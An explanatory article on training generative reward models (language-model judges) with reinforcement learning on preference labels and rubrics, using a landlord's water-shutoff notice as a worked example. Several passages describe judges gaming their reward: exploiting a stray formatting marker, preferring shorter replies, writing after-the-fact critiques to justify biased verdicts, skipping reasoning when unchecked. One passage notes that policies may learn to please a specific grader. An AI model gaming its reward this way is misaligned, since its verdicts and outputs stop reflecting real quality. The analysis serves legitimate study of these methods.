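# Training generative reward models with reinforcement learning on rubric-based preferences

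## What a generative reward model is and what it learns from

A generative reward model is a language model that judges the answers of other language models. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes an assessment (the critique), and ends with a verdict, which is either a choice between the answers or a score for each. Developers use the verdict as a reward when they train another model, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Older reward models, called scalar reward models, output only a number. Since 2025, several companies, including DeepSeek, Meta and NVIDIA, have trained generative judges with reinforcement learning.

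Reward models address a gap in ordinary training. A language model learns to predict the next word of a web page, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Training the model to imitate good answers closes only part of the gap. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, also matched human judgments poorly. Stiennon and colleagues therefore asked people to compare summaries and trained a model to predict which one people would pick.

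### A tenants' notice

For example, a landlord sends out a one-page notice about pipe maintenance. The most important fact, that the water will be off on Tuesday 14 May from 9 am to 1 pm, appears halfway down. A user pastes the notice into a chatbot and asks for a summary in under 60 words that includes the date of the shut-off.

Reply A opens with "Hello neighbours!" and has three bullet points: the water will be off from 9 am to 1 pm, please fill a few bottles beforehand, and ground-floor tenants should expect the plumber. It ends by thanking everyone for their patience but never gives the day. Reply B is plain: "Water will be off on Tuesday 14 May, 9 am to 1 pm, for pipe maintenance. Store drinking water beforehand. The plumber needs access to ground-floor flats."

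An annotator compares the two replies and marks B as better. That judgment is the label, and a preference pair consists of the prompt, the two replies and the label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 such pairs. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified their rating in 10 to 50 words. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. For the notice, the label might be 2, with this critique: "Reply A reads nicely but never gives the day, which the prompt asked for, so tenants cannot prepare. Reply B has the date, the hours and the instructions."

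### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a single number, r(x, y). Nobody tells the model what number an answer deserves. It learns from preference pairs, through a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(B is better than A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 for reply B gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. For the notice, this raises B's score and lowers A's, by a lot while the model still ranks A first and by very little once B is well ahead. The formula uses only differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it afterwards by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries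 averaged 0.

The trained reward model can score answers that no person has read, which makes reinforcement learning possible. In supervised training, a model learns to copy a given answer word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes text like the high-scoring answers more likely and text like the low-scoring answers less likely. The model trained this way is called the policy. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy strayed far from its starting point, partly because the reward model had only seen summaries of a certain kind and its scores for very different ones were unreliable. Their policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that used supervised training alone.

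The drawback is that the score comes without reasons. If a scalar model scored reply A higher, an engineer could not tell from the number whether the bullet points, the greeting or the length was responsible. Testing can sometimes identify the cause. Wang and colleagues gave their scalar model, trained on English data, pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It scored the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. A second model of the same design, trained on their multilingual data, lost only about six points in the same test, so the weakness depends heavily on the training data.

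### Writing the critique before the verdict

A generative judge writes a critique and then its verdict. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the judge can work through its evaluation in the critique and use that reasoning to reach a verdict.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, show the difference on a school arithmetic problem. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, and the solution under review overlooks the word "each" and puts the bundle at $8. A scalar model gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The generative model calculated the price as $16 ($20 less 20%), marked the step as wrong and answered "No" when asked whether the solution was correct. Its score, the probability of the word "Yes" averaged over many sampled critiques, was 0.0015. The gap was smaller for a wrong solution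 to a harder algebra problem, which the scalar model scored at 0.827 and the generative model at 0.438. These cases are hand-picked, but average results also favor the generative model. When it chose among candidate solutions to grade-school problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

Generative judges can sample several critiques of an answer. Scalar models can't, because they return the same number for the same answer every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this a main argument for generative judges in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They also distinguish pointwise judges, which score each answer by itself, from pairwise judges, which pick the better of two. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, so it can handle one answer, two or many.

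The advantage is smaller outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same human preferences. On RM-Bench, a test set of answer pairs with subtle errors and misleading style, the best generative judge scored 84.2% and the best scalar model 82.4%. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the scores were 75.1% and 73.7%. Averaging 32 critiques raised the generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%. These gains can't be attributed to the critique alone, because the generative judges started from a different model. The model behind the scalar versions had not worked as a generative judge, so the team switched to one already trained to reason. A single generative verdict also took more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar one, so the team considered generative judges much less practical for training policies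 and used its scalar models instead.

Reward models developed in overlapping stages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early work on reward models learned from human comparisons of text, reported considerable disagreement even between labelers who understood the task the same way. The work on summaries in 2020 and on instructions in 2022 made the scalar model standard. By 2023 researchers were skipping the training and prompting a strong chatbot to compare two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) praised such judges as scalable and explainable, but found that most favoured whichever answer came first and that padding an answer could make them prefer it. Researchers then began fine-tuning judges. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to imitate model-written critiques, and others used pairs of better and worse critiques. Reinforcement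 learning arrived in spring 2025, with DeepSeek-GRM in April and the NVIDIA judges and Meta's J1 in May. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained J1 on artificially constructed preference pairs.

### Two training loops

Reinforcement learning is now used at two stages, which papers describe in nearly the same words. It first trains the judge, then trains a policy with the finished judge supplying the reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open language models, covers both stages in turn.

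NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B, a large open reasoning model, to act as a judge. The model read a conversation and two answers, wrote about the answers' strengths and weaknesses, and then gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward was the negative of the total difference between these three numbers and the human ones, with a further 10 deducted if it broke the format. For example, if people gave answer A a 2, answer B a 5 and the pair a 6, a judge that wrote 3, 5 and 5 would receive −2, and one that wrote 5, 3 and 2 would receive −9. Over many such pairs, the training algorithm, GRPO, favours judgments that score above the average of their group.

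After finishing the judge, NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron 3 Nano, with no human labelling at this stage. Nemotron wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Judging every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so the team arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare only neighbours. This took 16 comparisons, each run in both orders. An answer's basic reward was its average score over the comparisons with its two neighbours.

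| | Training the judge | Training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that changes | The judge | The policy |
| What it writes | A critique and a verdict | An answer to the prompt |
| Source of the reward | Agreement with the human label | The finished judge's verdict |
| In the case of the notice | Verdicts on replies A and B | New summaries of the notice |

This came seven months after the NVIDIA data team called generative judges impractical for the job. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the judge also follows written principles, which let the developers steer the policy on topics such as safety and the model's own identity. The judge supplies rewards through most of the reinforcement learning instead of only in a separate stage.

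A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before giving a verdict with judges that output only a letter. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings the letter-only judges trained policies that reached higher peak performance. The two groups had also learned to judge in different ways, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

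### Rubrics and the weighted sum

A judge that writes free prose has a lot of freedom in how it justifies a choice. *RubricBench* (2026) describes generative judges as prone to rationalising after the fact, making up critiques to support a biased choice. A rubric is meant to limit that freedom. It is a list of written criteria for judging answers to a prompt, often with a weight for each. The idea comes from schools and educational testing. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, separate criteria were meant to keep a grader's overall impression from influencing the whole mark.

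Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here cₖ is the k-th criterion, wₖ is its weight, and s is the score of answer y on that criterion. In the simplest case, s is 1 if the criterion applies and 0 if it does not. A rubric for the notice could have four items, the last of which is a negative criterion. A negative criterion describes a fault and lowers the answer's overall score if the fault is present.

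| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date of the shut-off | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays under 60 words | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells tenants to store water beforehand | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spends words on greetings or thanks | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 4 | 10 |

The result depends on how good the criteria are. If the list also included "has a warm tone" and "uses bullet points" at 4 points each, reply A would win by 12 to 10 even though it still has no date. The sum also treats the criteria as independent and lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, which is not always appropriate. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* mentions safety, which typically works as a veto. For a tenant, the missing date is close to a veto as well.

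The best-known use of rubrics as a direct reward trains only the policy, not the judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Off-the-shelf GPT-4o-mini then graded the policy's answers against these criteria.

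Gunjal and colleagues divided the weighted sum by the total weight to make scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. With negative weights, this can produce a score above full marks. The weights in the table above add up to 9, so reply B would score 10/9. They avoided this by rewording pitfalls as virtues with a positive weight, such as "The response avoids misinformation". If the fourth item becomes "avoids greetings and thanks" at +1, reply B gets 11/11 and reply A gets 5/11.

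The strongest results came not from the weighted sum but from a variant in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that gave such marks without a rubric, this improved the policy's score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning to produce answers this grader scores highly. That is less likely to explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond.

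In a further experiment on HealthBench, policies trained on plain marks scored 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written without a reference gave 32.0%. Much of the rubrics' benefit thus came from what they conveyed about a good answer. In a separate comparison, dropping the pitfall items left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing pitfalls in advance has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

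### What a judge can learn from

The same pair of replies can be used to train the judge in several ways, which differ in how much information they give it about why B is better.

The bare label is the easiest signal to obtain. Whitehouse and colleagues gave their judge a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise, a scheme known as an outcome reward. They did not need people to produce the labels. For ordinary chat prompts, they had a model distort the instruction and answer the distorted version, and they labeled that answer as the worse one. If the distorted instruction left out the request for the date, the model would produce something very like reply A. A judge can earn this reward without sound reasoning, since a random guess between two replies is right half the time. A judge that prefers B "because it is shorter" earns the same reward as one that noticed the missing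 date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnGRICH* that training then reinforces the unreliable critique along with the correct verdict.

When a label comes with a rubric, the judge receives criteria or writes its own, and works through them before it decides. Some methods use contrastive rubric generation, which derives the criteria from the differences between a better and a worse answer. The reward may still depend only on the verdict, in which case nothing directly checks whether the rubric was sensible or whether the judge followed it. Before training their judge, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the criteria, or principles, matters. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the open model Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles filtered to keep those that had led to correct verdicts.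 The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8%. The filter needed the right answers in advance, so these results show that good criteria help, but not how a judge could find them unaided.

Scores for each criterion are more specific. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade each answer on every criterion, and the median grade becomes the target. The judge in training then earns a reward averaged over the criteria, plus a separate reward for well-formed output. For reply A, the targets would be 0, 1, 1, 1 in the order of the table. A judge that overlooks the missing date but grades the other three criteria correctly still earns three quarters of the content reward, even though the missing date decides the case. This training also does not grade the judge's free-form reasoning, and its targets are the judgments of other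 models.

A critique that names the fault comes closest to stating the reason for a preference. "Never gives the day" shows the trainer what a sound assessment of reply A has to mention, so the trainer can reward the content of the judge's critique as well as its verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, the judge gets a higher reward when its critique resembles the human one. Such critiques take a lot of work to produce, because a person has to read both answers closely and then write. In the training data of Li and colleagues, 12,000 of 60,000 preference pairs came with a human critique, all drawn from HelpSteer3, and the other 48,000 had only the label.

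## Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone

DeepSeek-GRM and J1 learned from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. Several other judges, which differ mainly in what they write before the verdict, learned from the same kind of reward.

### One training step

Take the landlord's notice again, where the label says that reply B is better. One training step goes like this:

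1. The judge reads the prompt and both replies and writes several separate judgments, say eight. Because the sampling is random, the critiques differ, and the verdicts may differ too.
2. A program finds the verdict in each judgment, usually between fixed tags at the end.
3. Each judgment earns 1 if its verdict is B and 0 otherwise. Some teams add a format reward, which checks that the judgment has the required layout.
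4. The program turns the eight rewards into advantages, which measure how far each judgment lies above or below the group's average.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the judge so that judgments with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average instead. For the i-th of G judgments, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

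Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If six of the eight judgments correctly pick B, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the judge learns nothing from that pair in that step.

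Groups in which all the verdicts agree become common as the judge improves. If the judge is right 75% of the time on a pair, about 90% of groups of eight verdicts contain both right and wrong ones. At 95% accuracy only a third do, and at 99% about one in thirteen. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs where the judge's verdicts differ.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that any two reward values give the same advantages, as long as the right verdict gets the higher one. Many teams give 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, which looks harsher than 1 and 0. In the example, this changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87, but the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73.

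That makes one result from Whitehouse and colleagues look odd. When they added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, their smaller judge's score fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on a test of 205 answer pairs with detailed instructions, and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. If their code used the standard formula and only two reward values occurred, the change should have had no effect, and these differences are chance variation between training runs. Many design comparisons in this field rely on differences of one to three points.

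### The full objective

GRPO maximises the following quantity, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RM-R1*, write out for judges:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|jᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here jᵢ is the i-th judgment, |jᵢ| is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and t indexes those tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current judge divided by its probability when it was sampled. Every token in a judgment, from the first word of the critique to the verdict, has the same advantage Aᵢ.

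The clip limits how much one batch of samples can change the judge. Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token in a correct judgment had a probability of 30%, raising that probability increases the objective only until it reaches 36%, or 1.2 times the old value. If the token was in a wrong judgment, lowering its probability helps only until it reaches 24%. The limit matters because the team sampled judgments for 1,024 pairs at a time and then updated the judge in portions of 128, so the judge had already changed by the time it reached the later portions.

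The last term penalizes the judge for drifting from a reference model, normally the judge as it was before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.001 and seven judgments per pair.

Leaving out PPO's extra network, as GRPO does, seems to help judges. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with different algorithms and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. GRPO reached 84.1% with Llama-3-8B and 85.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, while PPO reached 73.2% and 79.8%. They say PPO's extra network makes training unstable. A third algorithm that also lacks this network scored close to GRPO on both models, which fits their explanation.

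### What a guess earns

Rewarding only the verdict reinforces lucky guesses as much as careful judgments. Suppose that, in the worked example, four of the eight judgments on the notice find the missing date and pick B. The other four guess, and two of them happen to pick B. Six of the eight verdicts are again correct, and each of those six judgments gets +0.58 for every word of its critique.

Lucky guesses will be common because there are only two possible verdicts. Eight blind guesses between two replies include at least one correct guess 99.6% of the time. Luck matters much less in mathematics, where researchers first used this kind of reward for reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, eight blind guesses include a correct one less than 1% of the time.

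Over many samples, guessing still does worse than careful reading. In the example, the four guesses have an average advantage of −0.58 (two at +0.58 and two at −1.73), while the careful judgments average +0.58. So the reward favours careful reading over guessing, but not over a shortcut that matches the labels equally well. If careful reading agrees with the labels on 85% of the pairs and always picking the shorter reply agrees on 90%, the reward favours picking the shorter reply.

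Chen and colleagues found such a shortcut in Skywork Reward Preference, a widely used dataset. In about 30% of the pairs, all from one source, the rejected answer consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the preferred answer lacked. A judge could have earned nearly full reward on these pairs by looking for the marker. The team removed these pairs before training.

Chen and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning resists shortcuts better than imitation does. They compare a judge that relies on a trivial feature with one that relies on a sound feature, which by assumption always matches the label. If the two features disagree on a share ε of imitation examples and a share δ of reinforcement learning cases, switching from the trivial feature to the sound one reduces the imitation error by ε and raises the expected reward by δ. Imitation data usually consist of selected,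 high-quality examples, where the shortcut seldom fails. In that case δ is larger than ε, and reinforcement learning gives the judge a stronger incentive to use the sound feature.

The proof is valid, but it gives a judge limited protection because reinforcement learning produces many new critiques while the answer pairs come from a fixed dataset. On the pairs with the stray marker, the shortcut and the label almost never disagreed, so δ was close to zero and no amount of sampling would have exposed the shortcut.

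### RM-R1: a rubric for chat, a solution for problems

RM-R1 instructs the judge to classify each prompt as reasoning or chat before evaluating anything. Mathematics, coding and questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of deduction count as reasoning. Open conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests count as chat.

For a chat prompt, the judge writes a weighted rubric, justifies the criteria, and compares the two answers on each criterion, quoting or paraphrasing them as evidence. For a reasoning prompt, it first solves the problem and then checks both answers against its own solution. Chen and colleagues reason that a general list of criteria helps little with a mathematical problem, where correctness matters most. The tenants' notice would count as a chat prompt, and the judge would receive no separate reward for the rubric it writes.

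RM-R1 is trained in two stages. In the first, called distillation, it learns to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on difficult chat prompts, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote these after seeing the faulty draft and the right answer. A model that sees the answer can take shortcuts in its explanation, especially on reasoning tasks, as Liu and colleagues noticed when they used a similar method for DeepSeek-GRM. In the second stage, RM-R1 learns from about 64,000 further pairs through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

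Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
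| With rubrics and sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and the three later additions brought 0.6 to 0.7 points each, though Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. Sorting mainly helped on reasoning prompts. Distillation mostly helped on ordinary chat, where reinforcement learning had made the judge worse than the original model, and it lowered the reasoning score by about a point. The versions without distillation also earned a format reward, so the last step both adds distillation and removes that reward.

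Another comparison better shows the value of writing a critique. The team used supervised learning on all the data to train the same model to output only the verdict. This model nearly equalled RM-R1 on RewardBench, scoring 90.9% against 91.4%. On RMB, a broader test of helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 65.9% against 73.0%, and it averaged 77.4% over three test sets, against 81.2% for RM-R1. With distillation alone, on fewer than 9,000 examples, the model averaged 79.2%, so reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs added two points, far less than it added to the untrained model.

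Distillation also made training steadier. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model and no distillation, the judgments grew longer as the judge learned to reason, but the reward fell sharply near the end. After distillation, the reward rose smoothly. A hand-picked example suggests that distillation improved the quality of the judgments too. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and chatbot A lists eleven, some of them not typical of the disease. The judge without distillation gave weight to relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose A. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%, pointed out the doubtful symptoms and chose B.

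The choice of starting model also matters. Chen and colleagues trained some versions from models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason, skipping their own distillation step. At 32 billion parameters, the version built on a DeepSeek model scored 91.8% on the math portion of RM-Bench, compared with 80.2% for the one built on the general Qwen model. On RMB, it scored 69.8%, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen version. Both learned from the same kind of label, and each kept some of the strengths of its starting model.

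### What other judges are rewarded for

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles before it scores the answers, but its reward depends only on the scores. Liu and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the answer labeled best scores strictly higher than all others and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. When a training example has only one answer, the model must match its known score exactly. The principles still help, since average accuracy over four test sets fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without them.

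Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on judgments with correct verdicts, leaving out pairs that were too easy. That version already averaged 68.8%. With a single randomly sampled judgment, reinforcement learning raised the average only from 67.8% to 67.9%. When the team added up the scores from eight judgments, it raised the average from 69.3% to 70.6%. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore came from producing judgments that combine well.

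Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 without such preparation, applying GRPO directly to Llama models with 17,000 chat prompts and 5,000 mathematics problems. Meta had trained an earlier judge on the same data with DPO, an offline method that uses prepared pairs of better and worse judgments. On PPE, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 69.6%, compared with 67.9% for the earlier judge and 65.8% for the Llama model before this training. At 8 billion parameters, J1 led the earlier judge by 5.7 points.

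*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that also learns without example critiques, from about 420,000 pairs and a reward of 1 or −1. It starts from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. A control called DirectJudge uses the same data and starting model but gives its verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored only slightly higher than DirectJudge on RewardBench overall (91.2% against 90.4%). It scored 7.4 points higher on reasoning prompts (98.3% against 90.9%) but 4 points lower on hard chat (81.1% against 85.1%).

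In Think-J, Huang and colleagues also have the judge rate the strength of its preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and part of the reward depends on how close this rating is to the annotated strength. Giving this part a small weight raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score from 89.5% to 90.5%, but a larger weight lowered it to 74.8%. The 7-billion-parameter judge did best without the strength reward. Think-J's warm-up stage uses only 707 pairs, on which the untrained model had failed at least once in three attempts, with reasoning supplied by DeepSeek-R1. For Llama-3-8B, the warm-up raised accuracy from 68.8% to 76.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.1%.

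Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspected that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them properly. Their method in *Think Twice*, called branch-and-rethink, has the judge read the answers twice. In the first turn, the judge picks a few of nine fixed dimensions, such as factual accuracy or safety (2.5 on average on RM-Bench), and sketches possible problems in each answer. In the second turn, it rereads the answers to check for those problems and gives its verdict. Both turns receive the same reward, which depends on the verdict.

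The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 81.5% for the best RM-R1 model, which is more than twice the size. Part of this lead may come from the newer starting model and different training data. The team's ablations are better evidence for the method. Removing the second turn lowered the score by up to 3.7 points, and keeping two turns but replacing the first with one that had no particular focus lowered it by up to 2.8. Accuracy peaked at two turns and fell with three or four, perhaps because the judge started to find errors that were not there.

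| Judge | Starting model | Right / wrong verdict | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Chen and colleagues | General model with distillation, or a reasoning model | 1 / −1 | None |
| DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues | General model with fine-tuning on its filtered judgments | 1 / −1 | None, but a larger KL penalty |
| J1, Whitehouse and colleagues | General model | 1 / 0 | None |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | Reasoning model | 1 / −1 | None |
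| Think-J, Huang and colleagues | General model with 707 examples | 1 / 0, plus preference strength | −0.5 for a wrong format |
| Branch-and-rethink, Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3 models | 0 / −10 | −100 for a wrong format |

### Does the format need a reward?

Results on format rewards conflict. Whitehouse and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from adding one. Chen and colleagues also found no significant difference, which they attribute to RM-R1 having already learned the format during distillation. Think-J also had a warm-up stage, but its 32-billion-parameter version fell from 90.5% to 79.4% without the format reward.

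If the program finds no verdict, the judgment usually counts as wrong, so the judge learns to give a verdict even from a plain verdict reward. It does not learn to write a critique, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. When Jiao and colleagues removed their format check, the judge began to skip the reasoning and output only the answer.

The size of the format penalty changes what the judge learns first. Under the scheme of Jiao and colleagues, a group of eight judgments might contain five that are right (0), two that are wrong (−10) and one in the wrong format (−100). The mean reward is −15, and the advantages are +0.46, +0.15 and −2.62. Training slightly reinforces even the wrong verdicts because they follow the format. Once all the judgments in a group follow it, the advantages depend only on the verdict. The judge learns the format first and accuracy second, as Jiao and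 colleagues intended. Think-J's penalty is much milder. If preference strength is ignored, a right verdict in the wrong format earns 0.5, which is more than a wrong verdict earns in the right format.

### Pairwise verdicts and pointwise scores

Pairwise judging suits the training data, and comparing two answers directly can reveal differences that are easy to miss when reading one alone. The main weakness of pairwise judging is position bias, the tendency to change the verdict when the answers swap places. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict on 44% of the pairs in PPE Correctness, the part of PPE that tests for correct answers.

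To discourage position bias, the stricter version of J1 gives the judge a reward of 1 only if it picks the better answer in both presentation orders. A judge that always picks the first answer earns the ordinary reward half the time but never earns this one. A judge that guesses at random, independently in each order, earns it a quarter of the time. The stricter reward doesn't discourage shortcuts based on content, such as preferring the shorter answer, because they work equally well in both orders.

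The change raised the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% and reduced reversals from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order stayed about the same. A 70-billion-parameter J1 trained with the ordinary reward on both orders still reversed its verdict on about one pair in five.

A pointwise judge reads one answer at a time, so the order of the answers cannot affect it. Human scores for single answers are harder to obtain than preferences, and Whitehouse and colleagues trained their pointwise J1 without them. J1 scores each answer from 0 to 10. The program then compares the two scores for a pair, and both judgments receive a reward of 1 if the better answer scored higher. In the notice example, scores of 6 and 7 receive the same reward as 2 and 9. As in the Bradley-Terry model, training uses only the comparison between scores, so a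 7 has no fixed meaning.

Scoring each answer separately can produce ties. The 8-billion-parameter pointwise J1 gave both answers the same score on 9.4% of the pairs in PPE Correctness. It got 53.8% of the pairs right, and Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that it beats the pairwise judge, which was right in both orders on 39.1%. The comparison is uneven, because the pairwise judge had to succeed twice and the pointwise judge only once. If each tie counts as half right, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, while the pairwise judge averaged 58.8% over the two orders. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 71.9% for pointwise and 72.6% for pairwise. On this test, the pointwise judge is more consistent but no better at picking the right answer.

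Sampling more judgments reduces ties. Liu and colleagues add up the scores from 32 judgments, which turns a scale of 1 to 10 into one of 32 to 320. They shuffle the answers each time because DeepSeek-GRM reads all the answers together, so position bias can still affect the scores even though each answer gets its own.

The larger difference is in the number of judgments needed to rank many answers. A pointwise judge needs one per answer, while comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 496. *Reward Reasoning Model* tests a knockout tournament, which needs only 31 judgments but finds just the winner. When choosing among eight solutions to mathematics problems with the larger judge, the tournament selected a correct solution 90.0% of the time. Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score for every answer, reached 90.3%. The tournament therefore loses little accuracy when only the best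 answer is needed. Training a policy usually requires a reward for every answer, so the extra comparisons are harder to avoid there.

### The case for the label

Labels for the verdict are easy to obtain. *Reward Reasoning Model* combines an existing preference collection with labels from GPT-4o and from programs that check answers to mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues point out that their reward works with any preference dataset. Rewarding the critique as well would require a way to grade it.

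Accuracy also rises, often by a lot. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model into J1 raised the share of JudgeBench pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 48.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek-GRM improved from 66.1% to 68.7% on average, even without its preparatory fine-tuning. This training can also tolerate poor labels. Huang and colleagues split a preference collection into four groups by estimated quality and trained judges on each. With the worst labels, a scalar model did worse than random guessing, while Think-J stayed fairly stable.

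More elaborate rewards have often given disappointing results. Jiao and colleagues rewarded the first turn of their judge separately, which nearly doubled the computation and gave a noisy signal. They also had the judge predict the strength of the preference on a scale from −3 to 3, and it became worse at picking the winner. Graded scores don't always have this effect, since NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano on them. Still, simple rewards have worked well enough that Chen and colleagues titled a slide in their conference talk on RM-R1 "Single Correctness Reward is Enough".

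Training such a judge takes relatively little compute, but running it is slow. On two H100 processors, the 8-billion-parameter branch-and-rethink judge took 9.5 seconds per pair, while a 70-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.25 seconds but was 3.8 points less accurate. Generative judges are not always more accurate, however. A scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained on their own data scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM.

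All these figures measure how often the verdict is right, which is also what training rewards. Researchers have since begun to measure how often a right verdict comes with the wrong reasons.

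## Training a model to write the rubric

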